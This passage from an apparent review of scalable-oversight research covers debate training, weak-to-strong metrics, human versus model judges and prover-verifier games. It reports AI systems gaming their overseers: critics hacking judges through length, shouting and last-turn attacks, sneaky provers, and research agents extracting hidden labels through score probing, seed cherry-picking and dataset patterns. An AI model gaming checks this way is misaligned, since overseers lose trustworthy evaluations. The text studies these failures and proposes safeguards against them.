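The gap is narrow, so this figure is uncertain. The paper's confidence limits imply standard errors of roughly 0.45 points for the baseline, 0.54 for debate and 0.74 for the ceiling. These would give the PGR a standard error of about 0.15 (the paper doesn't calculate one), so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.75. The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Kenton and colleagues say their estimate of a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak is overconfident for the same reason. The data come from three baseline runs, four debate runs and one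 ceiling run.

Kenton and colleagues measured from the baseline, but Burns and colleagues measured from the weak overseer's own score, which here would be the judge's 66.70%. The second row of the table is recalculated from the published accuracies and doesn't appear in the paper.

| Floor | PGR of the baseline | PGR of debate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's peak, 72.63% | 0 | 2.11/4.67 ≈ 0.45 |
| Judge's own accuracy, 66.70% | 5.93/10.60 ≈ 0.56 | 8.04/10.60 ≈ 0.76 |

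Debate looks much better when measured from the lower floor, although it still added only 2.11 points. Most of the 0.76 comes from ordinary training against the judge, which achieves 0.56 without a critic. The right figure is 0.45 for deciding whether to add debate to RLAIF, and 0.76 for comparisons with weak-to-strong results that start from the overseer.

Both rows understate debate's advantage over the baseline, because Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to find the best point in each training run. Developers in a target domain wouldn't have those answers, so they could find that point only by luck. Debate's advantage would be larger in a comparison at the end of training.

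### When the critic hacks the judge

These results depended on restraining the critic. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer, and the critic soon won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably result in a hacked judge unless developers restrict the players.

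Even without an answer key, developers in a target domain would notice that something was wrong if a critic won nearly every debate, but they couldn't easily tell whether the critic was cheating or the solver was failing. The 150-word limit also may not leave enough room to explain a subtle error.

The limit reduced the critic's bad behaviour but did not end it. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even though its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe the critic using bold and capital letters to demand a verdict against the solver. They can tolerate a dishonest critic as long as the solver improves, but they worry that the restrictions needed to control the critic may also suppress valid objections.

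Another team ran a similar experiment at about the same time, and its critic did exploit the judge. The team trained an open-weight Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on the harder questions in MATH, an older benchmark of competition problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. Debate again produced a better solver than training against the judge alone. But the critic learned to harshly condemn every solution, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first, then attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The plotted runs used a single random seed.

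In one kind of hacking, the solver persuades the judge to accept wrong answers, and in the other, the critic persuades it to reject right ones. MCC falls in both cases, but a measure that counted only accepted wrong answers would have missed the second.

Kenton and colleagues think the results differ mainly because the Qwen model had nearly saturated its dataset before training began. It already solved almost all the problems and could tell right solutions from wrong ones. They think this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, a few hundred words. In the DeepMind experiment, the solver and critic both still had a lot to learn. When almost all the solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find, so unfair attacks are its main way to win.

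Saturation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's own critic took over in the preliminary runs without a word limit. The limit on critiques may matter at least as much. The other critic could write up to 768 tokens per turn, several times DeepMind's longest limit. The experiments also differed in these ways:

- DeepMind's judge had to rule only on the final answer, while the other critic often won by calling a solution incomplete as a proof.
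- DeepMind's judge came from the same family as the model it judged.
- DeepMind used more capable models and let them reason privately at length.

Repeating the MATH experiment with a 100-word limit on critiques would help to separate the effect of the limit from that of saturation.

### How much training the critic needs

DeepMind's preliminary runs, which kept the critic fixed, did no better than the baseline, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a different result with a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each question it sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, then simulated training by increasingly favouring the solutions and critiques that scored best with the judge.

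When Arcadia Alignment optimised solutions against the judge alone on programming problems, the judge's approval rose and accuracy fell, as in the DeepMind baseline. Adding a critic fixed this. Optimising the critic as well made no measurable difference, but the main experiment covered only 28 questions, and the solver had almost saturated some of them by then, which left little for a better critic to improve. The method also selects among answers to one question at a time, so it can't reproduce a trick that a model learns on one problem and uses on all the others, such as the impersonation in DeepMind's baseline.

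Whether further turns of debate help depends on the judge. Kenton and colleagues found no advantage in letting the solver reply to the critique when they used the standard judge. They then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its written response to under 50 words. With this judge, the version with a reply did best, followed by critique alone and then the baseline. Training with the weakened judge and a reply produced a solver nearly as accurate as training with the standard judge and one critique. The arguments were poor, with the critic often inventing quotations from the solution and the solver answering with accusations in capital letters.

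### When a critic helps a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) examines the judge's role in debate without training any models. The researchers paired strong debaters with weaker judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One debater proposed a solution, a critic chose whether to agree with it, and the judge then decided whether it was correct. They compared this with a form of consultancy in which a single model argues for its own answer, with no obligation to defend a wrong one.

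They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions so that a judge can't do well by approving everything. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that always approves is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

Debate raised macro-F1 over consultancy by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 percentage points for three of the five pairings and made no significant difference for the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither was true of the other two pairings. One of those judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but only 31% under debate, where it mostly summarised the arguments. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals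 had no measurable effect.

In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added three pairings on mathematics. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 for all eight. The "solution alone" column is the closest to DeepMind's baseline.

| Domain | Debater / judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
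| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

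Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight as successes for debate, including two on mathematics. That count depends on the choice of baseline. In mathematics, every judge did worse with consultancy than when reading the solution alone, because judges too easily believed a model defending its own answer. Compared with reading the solution alone, debate helped only the larger Qwen pairing, by about 5 points. It made no difference to gpt-oss and hurt the smaller Qwen pairing by 5 points.

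One commenter objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't really an adversary, and that macro-F1 could favour debate just because debate makes judges approve less often. Elasky and colleagues accepted the first point. They responded to the second by showing that plain accuracy also improved in all five successes, by 2.5 to 10.9 points.

The study also shows how saturation can hide an effect. When Elasky and colleagues gave a stronger judge the same transcripts of the larger Qwen pairing's programming debates, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge did better without a critic, so macro-F1 under consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while under debate it barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. A researcher who had tried only the stronger judge might have dismissed debate as hardly worth using. The tasks therefore need to leave room for improvement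 in the judge's score without the technique, as well as in the solver's score. Such tasks are hard to find. Elasky and colleagues abandoned several datasets because their models had saturated them, and others because too many of the labels were wrong.

Better verdicts in a single round don't guarantee a better training signal. When the critic was wrong, recall for the larger Qwen pairing's judge (the share of cases it classified correctly) fell from 0.875 to 0.466. Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of debate's benefit comes from judges accepting what a well-informed critic says without checking it. In training, a critic could learn to exploit that deference.

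### How the test differs from humans overseeing superhuman AI

Kenton and colleagues list several differences between their experiment and the situation it is meant to represent, starting with the overseer. Their judge and solver have similar architectures and learned from similar data. A human overseeing a superhuman system, or a weak trusted model overseeing a much stronger untrusted one, could fail in ways that this pair doesn't. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate can help human judges, but that experiment involved no training against the judges. Kenton and colleagues reply that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, in which case their setup is closer to real practice than one with human judges.

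The subject matter also differs. Every problem in the experiment has a definite answer, and a judge can check a mathematical argument step by step. On fuzzy tasks, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive.

Scoring only the final answer creates another mismatch, which partly puts debate at a disadvantage. If the critic finds a real flaw in the reasoning, the judge still has to decide whether the answer is wrong, which is harder than confirming the flaw because a flawed argument can reach the right number. Elasky and colleagues saw the opposite problem in trial debates on mathematics, where a critic approved a correct answer without checking the step it depended on. The debate still counted as a success because the answer matched the key.

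The models also had no hidden aims, though Kenton and colleagues told some solvers to give wrong answers that looked convincing. Early in training, one of them wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training soon overrode the instruction, and these solvers reached about the same peak accuracy as the others. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because an instruction in a prompt is easier to train away than a disposition the model has learned. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win. They propose starting debate training before a model is so misaligned that two copies of it could cooperate to fool the judge.

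## Whether a weak model can stand in for a human overseer

Language models were the judges in most of the debate experiments described so far, mainly because human judges are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgements from people and more than 75,000 from models. For *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 for each of 48 questions, or about $89,000 before bonuses. Results from model judges are informative about human oversight only if people respond to the technique in a similar way, and few experiments have checked this.

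### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues used human overseers in the first sandwiching experiment in 2022. The overseers answered multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant. MMLU draws largely on practice exams for school, university and professional subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words. A five-minute limit kept participants from reading the whole story.

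Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person per task who had scored higher alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) than the model, because sandwiching requires overseers who know less than the model. They acknowledge that excluding these people makes it harder to observe cases where the model's help is useless.

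| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about 10 points higher than the model did at its best. They also became overconfident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, above their accuracy. Even when the four people's combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

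Bowman and colleagues did not think this simple method would be good enough to oversee more capable systems. They had told participants the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do in a target domain, and they saw participants accept false claims that sounded plausible.

### Answering what they knew and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and looked for the source of the improvement. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. A replication with a stronger model showed a larger difference, 3.6 versus 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

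A rough calculation, which appears in neither paper, shows how much this strategy could achieve. Someone who knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 57.2% therefore implies that *k* is about 0.43. If this person instead takes the model's answer on the other 57% of questions, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, the expected score is

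0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756

The participants scored 75.4%, close to the calculated score. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know and that the model does as well on the questions they don't know as on the others. But the match means participants could have reached their score without finding any mistakes in the model's reasoning.

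The strategy works only as long as people know things that the model doesn't. The same person would add about two points to a model that is right 95% of the time, and nothing to a model that knew everything the person knew.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. People may write more messages about harder questions. On QuALITY, the number of messages had no relation to accuracy, and the strategy would have been of little use because nobody had time to read the story. Participants there checked the model by asking it for quotations and looking them up in the text, which requires a reliable text to search.

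### When the overseers have little to add

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects that participants were unlikely to know: contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. Every question had two options, and the model's own answer was right for three-quarters of them.

In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, using advice on cross-examination from participants in Bowman and colleagues' study. They scored 55% before the conversation and 71% after. If they had always accepted the answer GPT-3.5 gave when asked directly, they would have scored 75%.

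In the published counts, the model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants got 72 of these right. In 20 of the 72, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. But participants also failed to give the right answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where the model's direct answer was right, so they scored lower overall than the model's direct answers. Catching contradictions would be much less effective against a model that deceived people consistently.

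Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for each option, a brief form of debate. This did not significantly change their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues point out that a 2024 experiment with weak model judges had the same two results. Unlike the people, however, the model judges did worse with debate when the stronger model was right, so in this case their results carried over to people only in part.

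The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. The 106 freelancers read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half also got a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. A separate group of ten people with no AI help also scored 73%. The lists may have been too poor to help, since experts thought only about 40% of the points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

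Online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. A $15 bonus for each correct answer, offered to the second wave of participants, did not prevent this. Several participants took the lack of contradicting evidence as confirmation, and one who answered wrongly wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They cite evidence that language models have this bias too, so a model overseer might have the same problem, but nobody has shown that it would have it to the same degree.

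People also differ from one another far more than repeated runs of one model do, so a single model judge can't represent the range of human scores. Two of the ten unassisted people scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 freelancers, while two others scored 50% and 58%.

### Debate with human judges

Carro and colleagues tested debate over several turns, which neither of these experiments did. They used both people and models as judges. Their questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion, exascale computing and images of black holes, with ten narrower subtopics for each.

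Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement, for instance that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. Carro and colleagues kept roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs in each group, which let them measure how often debate corrected a mistaken judge and how often it misled a correct one.

Participants then chose between two specific statements. In one case, they had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely funded exploratory research and lost interest. After choosing, they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy baseline, participants instead questioned a single copy that defended an assigned statement.

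Accuracy in the debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer switched away from it. Random second-guessing would have changed answers at similar rates in both directions. In the consultancy group, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57% to 73%.

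The 507 participants were spread over five experiments, so the debate result comes from 92 people and the consultancy result from 80. The debate group also started 10 points lower than the consultancy group. Their final scores differ by 9 points with a standard error of nearly 8, which is too uncertain to show that people are more accurate after debate than after consultancy. More than four in ten people in the debate group still chose the false statement after the debate.

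The table compares the people with six of the eight model judges.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

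The people gained more from debate than any of the models did, but most of the models were still far more accurate afterwards. Those models already knew most of the answers, so debate could help them on only a few questions and could mislead them on many.

Carro and colleagues tried to make the models more like mistaken people by assigning them true or false general beliefs in the prompt. This lowered their starting accuracy to around 50%. Debate then raised accuracy to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 54% to 61% for GPT-4o, but made no significant difference for the other three commercial models. The prompt told models to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to revise it if they met strong reasons. A model may therefore have kept its false belief because it was following the first instruction, not because the debate was unconvincing.

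Another limitation is that the questions are short and factual, and no specialists verified the statements. For example, the answer key includes the general statement that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. Whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ.

An earlier experiment found much closer agreement between people and models. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who had read debates judged 70.1% of factual claims correctly, and two ordinary model judges scored 69.8% and 70.7%. Every type of judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Giving model judges human-like personas raised their accuracy to as much as 78.5%, which moved them further from the human score.

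People and models can get equal scores but make different mistakes. On two-option questions, two judges who are each right 70% of the time could disagree on as many as 60% of the questions. These differences matter most when a model trains against the judge. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which strong model judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but were biased by the order of the answers and favoured long ones. The judges also favoured their own writing, a bias with no obvious equivalent in people.

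### Solutions that a small model can check

The best evidence that results with small models carry over to people comes from a different technique. At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could check. Their method, checkability training, repeats two steps:

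1. The small model, called the verifier, trains on known answers to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
2. The large model, called the prover, trains in two roles. In its "helpful" role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

In the next round, a new verifier trains on solutions that include the previous round's sneaky ones. The aim is to approach *completeness*, where the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts its solutions, and *soundness*, where the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same type could write.

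Kirchner and colleagues then gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When they trained the large model only to get correct answers, its solutions grew long and eventually unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate. With checkability training, the contractors became faster and more accurate with each round. By the end, they judged the helpful solutions about as well as those the model wrote before training, although the model now solved many more problems. The contractors also found sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds, but that result comes from a pilot with design flaws.

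Leike, who worked on the project, called the transfer to people its most surprising result, because the problems were easy and the verifiers small. The size of the verifier mattered. Training worked with verifiers that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for the verifier to check reliably. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

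Unlike overseers in a target domain, the contractors were short of time rather than knowledge, since most adults could check school mathematics given a few minutes. The method also needs true answers during training, and its solutions were less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. Leike suggested avoiding it by letting the model think privately before writing a readable solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) similarly has one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into a checkable form, and reports no such loss.

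These results may differ from Carro and colleagues' because clear steps help almost any reader, whereas the effect of a debate depends on what the judge already believes. If so, small models would be better stand-ins for people in tests of whether an explanation is readable than in tests of whether an argument changes someone's mind. The experiments also differ in subject, models and task, so this is only a hypothesis.

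### Choosing overseers and baselines

Model overseers are good enough for early screening, such as comparing limits on critique length or checking whether training collapses. They are also the right choice when a model will do the overseeing in real use. For screening, the model's unaided accuracy should be close to that of the people it stands in for. Current models know so many facts that achieving this will often require questions about a text the judge can't see.

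Screening can also rule out techniques that would have helped people. A team that used only Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge on Carro and colleagues' questions would probably have rejected debate. It is safer to use judges from several model families, and to keep a technique if it failed only because the judges already knew the answers.

Researchers need to run a human trial before claiming that a technique helps people oversee a model, especially if the technique works by persuasion or a model has been trained against the judge. Such trials have to be large. Recchia and colleagues calculated that they needed 106 people answering 48 questions each for a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about 8 points.

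Researchers can reduce the cost by combining both kinds of judge. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes having models rate every item and people rate a subsample. In the simplest case, with a random subsample, the estimate of the average human rating is

(average predicted human rating over all items) + (average of human rating − predicted rating over the subsample)

The predictions come from the model's ratings, and the second term corrects their average error. The better the model predicts people's ratings, the fewer human ratings are needed. Suppose people and a model are each right 70% of the time, and researchers have 2,000 model verdicts and 200 human ones. If the two agree on 80% of items, the estimate of human accuracy is about as precise as one from 270 human verdicts alone. If they agree on 95%, it is as precise as one from about 660. The paper recommends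 collecting more human ratings for the types of item where the model predicts them poorly.

Any trial also needs baselines that reveal whether overseers are merely deferring to the model.

| Baseline | What it means if the technique does no better |
|---|---|
| Overseer alone | The model's help adds nothing |
| Always accepting the model's answer | The overseer adds nothing |
| Overseer's own answer when confident, otherwise the model's | The gain may come only from combining what each already knew |
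| Open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it prefers | The technique adds nothing to hearing the model's own case |

The usual form of consultancy is a poor test for deference, because a judge who always believes the model scores only 50%. Open consultancy is harder to beat. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant in which an oversight technique had beaten it.

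Scoring participants separately on the questions the model gets right and those it gets wrong also shows whether they defer to it. In the experiment with GPT-3.5, participants scored about 82% on the first group and 38% on the second, whereas always deferring would have scored 100% and 0%. Repeating a trial with a stronger model and harder questions is a further check, because an advantage that comes only from what people already know will shrink as the model learns the same things.

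## Carrying a technique to new domains and to frontier models

A technique that works in one testbed domain may fail in another. Researchers can check for this before they reach the target domain by moving the technique between fields with known answers. Several teams tried similar transfers in 2026, with results ranging from near-perfect scores to harm.

### Tuning on some domains and scoring on another

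Cross-validation over domains estimates how well a technique will do in a field where nobody has tuned it. Suppose researchers have answer keys for mathematics, physics, code and medicine. They would proceed as follows:

1. Set medicine aside.
2. Tune the technique on the other three domains, using their true answers freely.
3. Freeze the technique, including its prompts, its training settings and the rule for adjusting anything that has to change with the domain.
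4. Apply it to medicine without using any true answers, then score the result once against the medical answer key.
5. Start again with a different domain set aside, until each of the four has had its turn.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), a study of how models handle unfamiliar kinds of data, calls the basic procedure leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. It also covers two alternatives. Researchers can set aside some questions from every domain, but this assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones. They can also pick the settings that score best on the test domain itself. The study calls this an oracle and limits it to 20 queries per algorithm, but a developer working in a target domain can't make any.

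The average of the four scores measures the tuning procedure more than any one version of the technique, because each round may end with slightly different settings. If researchers see a poor score in medicine, change the technique and repeat the procedure, they have tuned on all four domains, and the average is no longer a fair estimate. They can guard against this by keeping a fifth domain out of the whole process until the end.

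### Why domains count for more than questions

A domain may have thousands of questions, but they all share whatever is peculiar to that domain. Suppose a technique's true gain varies between domains with a standard deviation of σ_d, and its gain on single questions varies within a domain with a standard deviation of σ_q. With *D* domains and *n* questions in each, the standard error of the average gain is

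√(σ_d²/*D* + σ_q²/(*D* × *n*))

Adding questions to each domain shrinks only the second term. The table shows the effect when σ_d is 6 percentage points and σ_q is 50.

| Domains | Questions in each | Total questions | Standard error of the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3.6 points |
| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.5 points |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 1.4 points |

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for leaderboards that rank AI agents. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a ranking from 0.44 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. This assumes that the extra benchmarks are as informative as the first. The leaderboards rank models rather than oversight techniques, but the variances add up in the same way.

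The same reasoning applies within a domain when questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that if the scores in a group are perfectly correlated, the whole group counts as one observation. On one reading comprehension test, accounting for the groups tripled the standard error.

Even a precise average can mislead a developer who needs to know the gain in one target domain. If gains across domains follow a normal distribution with the σ_d used above, a technique with an average gain of 5 points does harm in about one domain in five.

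Researchers can also count successes. If a technique helps in all *D* domains they try, the highest failure rate compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*D*). This is 45% for five domains and 26% for ten, and it falls below 5% only after 59 domains without a failure. The formula is valid only if the testbeds are a random sample of the fields the technique is meant for, but researchers choose testbeds because they have answer keys.

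### Nine agents and one dataset

Anthropic's automated research experiment of April 2026 tested its methods in two new domains. Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. Each agent worked in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment), shared findings and code with the others, and submitted predictions to a server that returned the performance gap recovered (PGR).

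The agents worked on chat preferences, where the best method tuned by human researchers had a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000. They did much better when each started from a different direction, even a vague one such as reweighting the data. Without separate directions, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

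Most of their methods used the strong model's own knowledge to decide which weak labels to trust. One, with a PGR of 0.93, used contrast-consistent search to find a direction in the strong model's activity, then gave more weight to training examples where this direction agreed with the weak label. Another, *EM posterior*, had a PGR of 0.78. It worked in four steps:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which answer it prefers, using several prompts and both orders of the answers.
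2. Estimate how often the weak teacher errs on different kinds of example.
3. Combine the two into a probability that each label is right, and train the strong model on these probabilities.
4. Repeat the estimate twice, using the trained model's predictions in place of the untrained model's preferences.

Wen and colleagues then applied two methods discovered on chat preferences to mathematics and code. They allowed themselves to retune settings such as the learning rate but not to add or remove components. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a news post about the experiment, gives the scores. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline. The second-best had 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that the second method relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before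 any training, which were much weaker on code.

The best method's two scores are encouraging, but they are too few to predict how it would perform in a third domain. Treating them as a sample of two gives a 95% confidence interval for the average PGR of about −2.3 to 3.7, which rules out almost nothing. The test was also less strict than full cross-validation because the researchers could adjust settings after moving to the new domain. In a target domain, they would have to choose those settings without true labels.

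### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The agents had worked with a strong model of four billion parameters. Wen and colleagues tested whether the agents' ideas would help a model in commercial use by trying one on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

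The two published accounts differ about which method the trial tested. Anthropic's news post says it was the agents' most effective method. The technical post by Wen and colleagues calls it one of the top-performing ideas and identifies it as EM posterior, whose PGR of 0.78 was well below the record of 0.97. If the technical post is right, the trial did not test the method that scored 0.97.

Wen and colleagues trace the failure to the first step of EM posterior. They made Sonnet 4 choose between answers A and B with a single token and measured how strongly it preferred one. On the production data, these preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew, because they hadn't tried letting it reason before choosing. More generally, they note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure specific to the data and models the agents used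 to find them.

A team that tunes only on small models may also discard a technique that would have helped on frontier models. Methods based on reinforcement learning mostly failed in the agents' experiments because the models weren't capable enough, and Wen and colleagues think some might work on larger ones.

Testing a technique on models of several sizes gives more information than testing it on only a small model and a large one. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* did this for a method that uses a lie detector during training. At the most sensitive detector setting, the rate of undetected deceptive answers fell from 34% in a Llama model with one billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. The trend was noisier at less sensitive settings, especially in the Qwen family. Unlike a single success on a small model, a steady trend like Llama's is some reason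 to expect the method to work on the next larger model.

### How the agents got at the answers

Wen and colleagues removed all the true labels from the agents' sandboxes, but the agents still found several ways to obtain or guess them, none of which the researchers had predicted.

Some agents used patterns in the data. The mathematics set contained several proposed solutions to each problem, and one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right. It told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak teacher. On code, agents could run the programs they were supposed to judge. A method that does this gets a high PGR, but it can't be used in a domain where no test can settle the answer.

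Other agents exploited luck. Training a model involves random choices set by a starting number called a seed, so the same method gives slightly different results with different seeds. One agent tried many seeds, kept the model with the best test score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. Each round selected for luck on the test questions as well as real improvement.

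Agents also worked out individual labels from the scores. If an agent changes one prediction and resubmits, the PGR goes up if the new prediction is right and down if it is wrong. With *N* test questions, the change is

1 / (*N* × gap between the weak teacher and the ceiling)

For 1,000 questions and a gap of 20 percentage points, that is 0.005. An agent that sees exact scores could therefore work out every label with 1,001 submissions, one to start and one for each question. The agents in the experiment extracted labels only for the five examples where their predictions were least certain. Rounding the scores would make this harder but wouldn't prevent it, because an agent can change many predictions at once.

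Anthropic says it detected these hacks and disqualified the entries. The second test set in each domain, which contained a different kind of question, would not have been enough to catch them. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data scored well on the second set too. This makes sense for the most-common-answer trick, because the answer that several capable models give most often is likely to be right whichever competition the problem comes from. Changing the questions doesn't prevent this if the researchers collect the candidate answers in the same way.

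Each leak suggests a rule for the final test.

| How information leaked | Rule for the final test |
|---|---|
| Patterns in the dataset gave away the labels | Use a domain that other people assembled in a different way, and check whether a simple program can predict the labels from surface features |
| Agents kept the luckiest seeds | Fix the seeds in advance and report the average over all of them |
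| Agents inferred labels from changes in the score | Return one score, after the predictions are final |
| Agents ran the code they were judging | Remove any tool that would not settle the answer in the target domain |
| Researchers retuned settings in the new domain | Freeze the settings, or write down a rule for choosing them without true labels |

Human researchers need these rules as much as AI agents do. Once a team has seen its score on a final domain, that domain becomes part of the tuning set for every later version of the technique.

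### Ten alignment failures

Wen and colleagues recommended that future agents search on several datasets at once and that researchers test the results on entirely new ones. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reported an experiment along these lines. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open-weight models. Teams of five agents worked on one behaviour at a time for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

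For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. They saw the scores but never the test questions. On each benchmark, the share of the safety gap that a method closed was

(score after training − score before training) / (perfect score − score before training)

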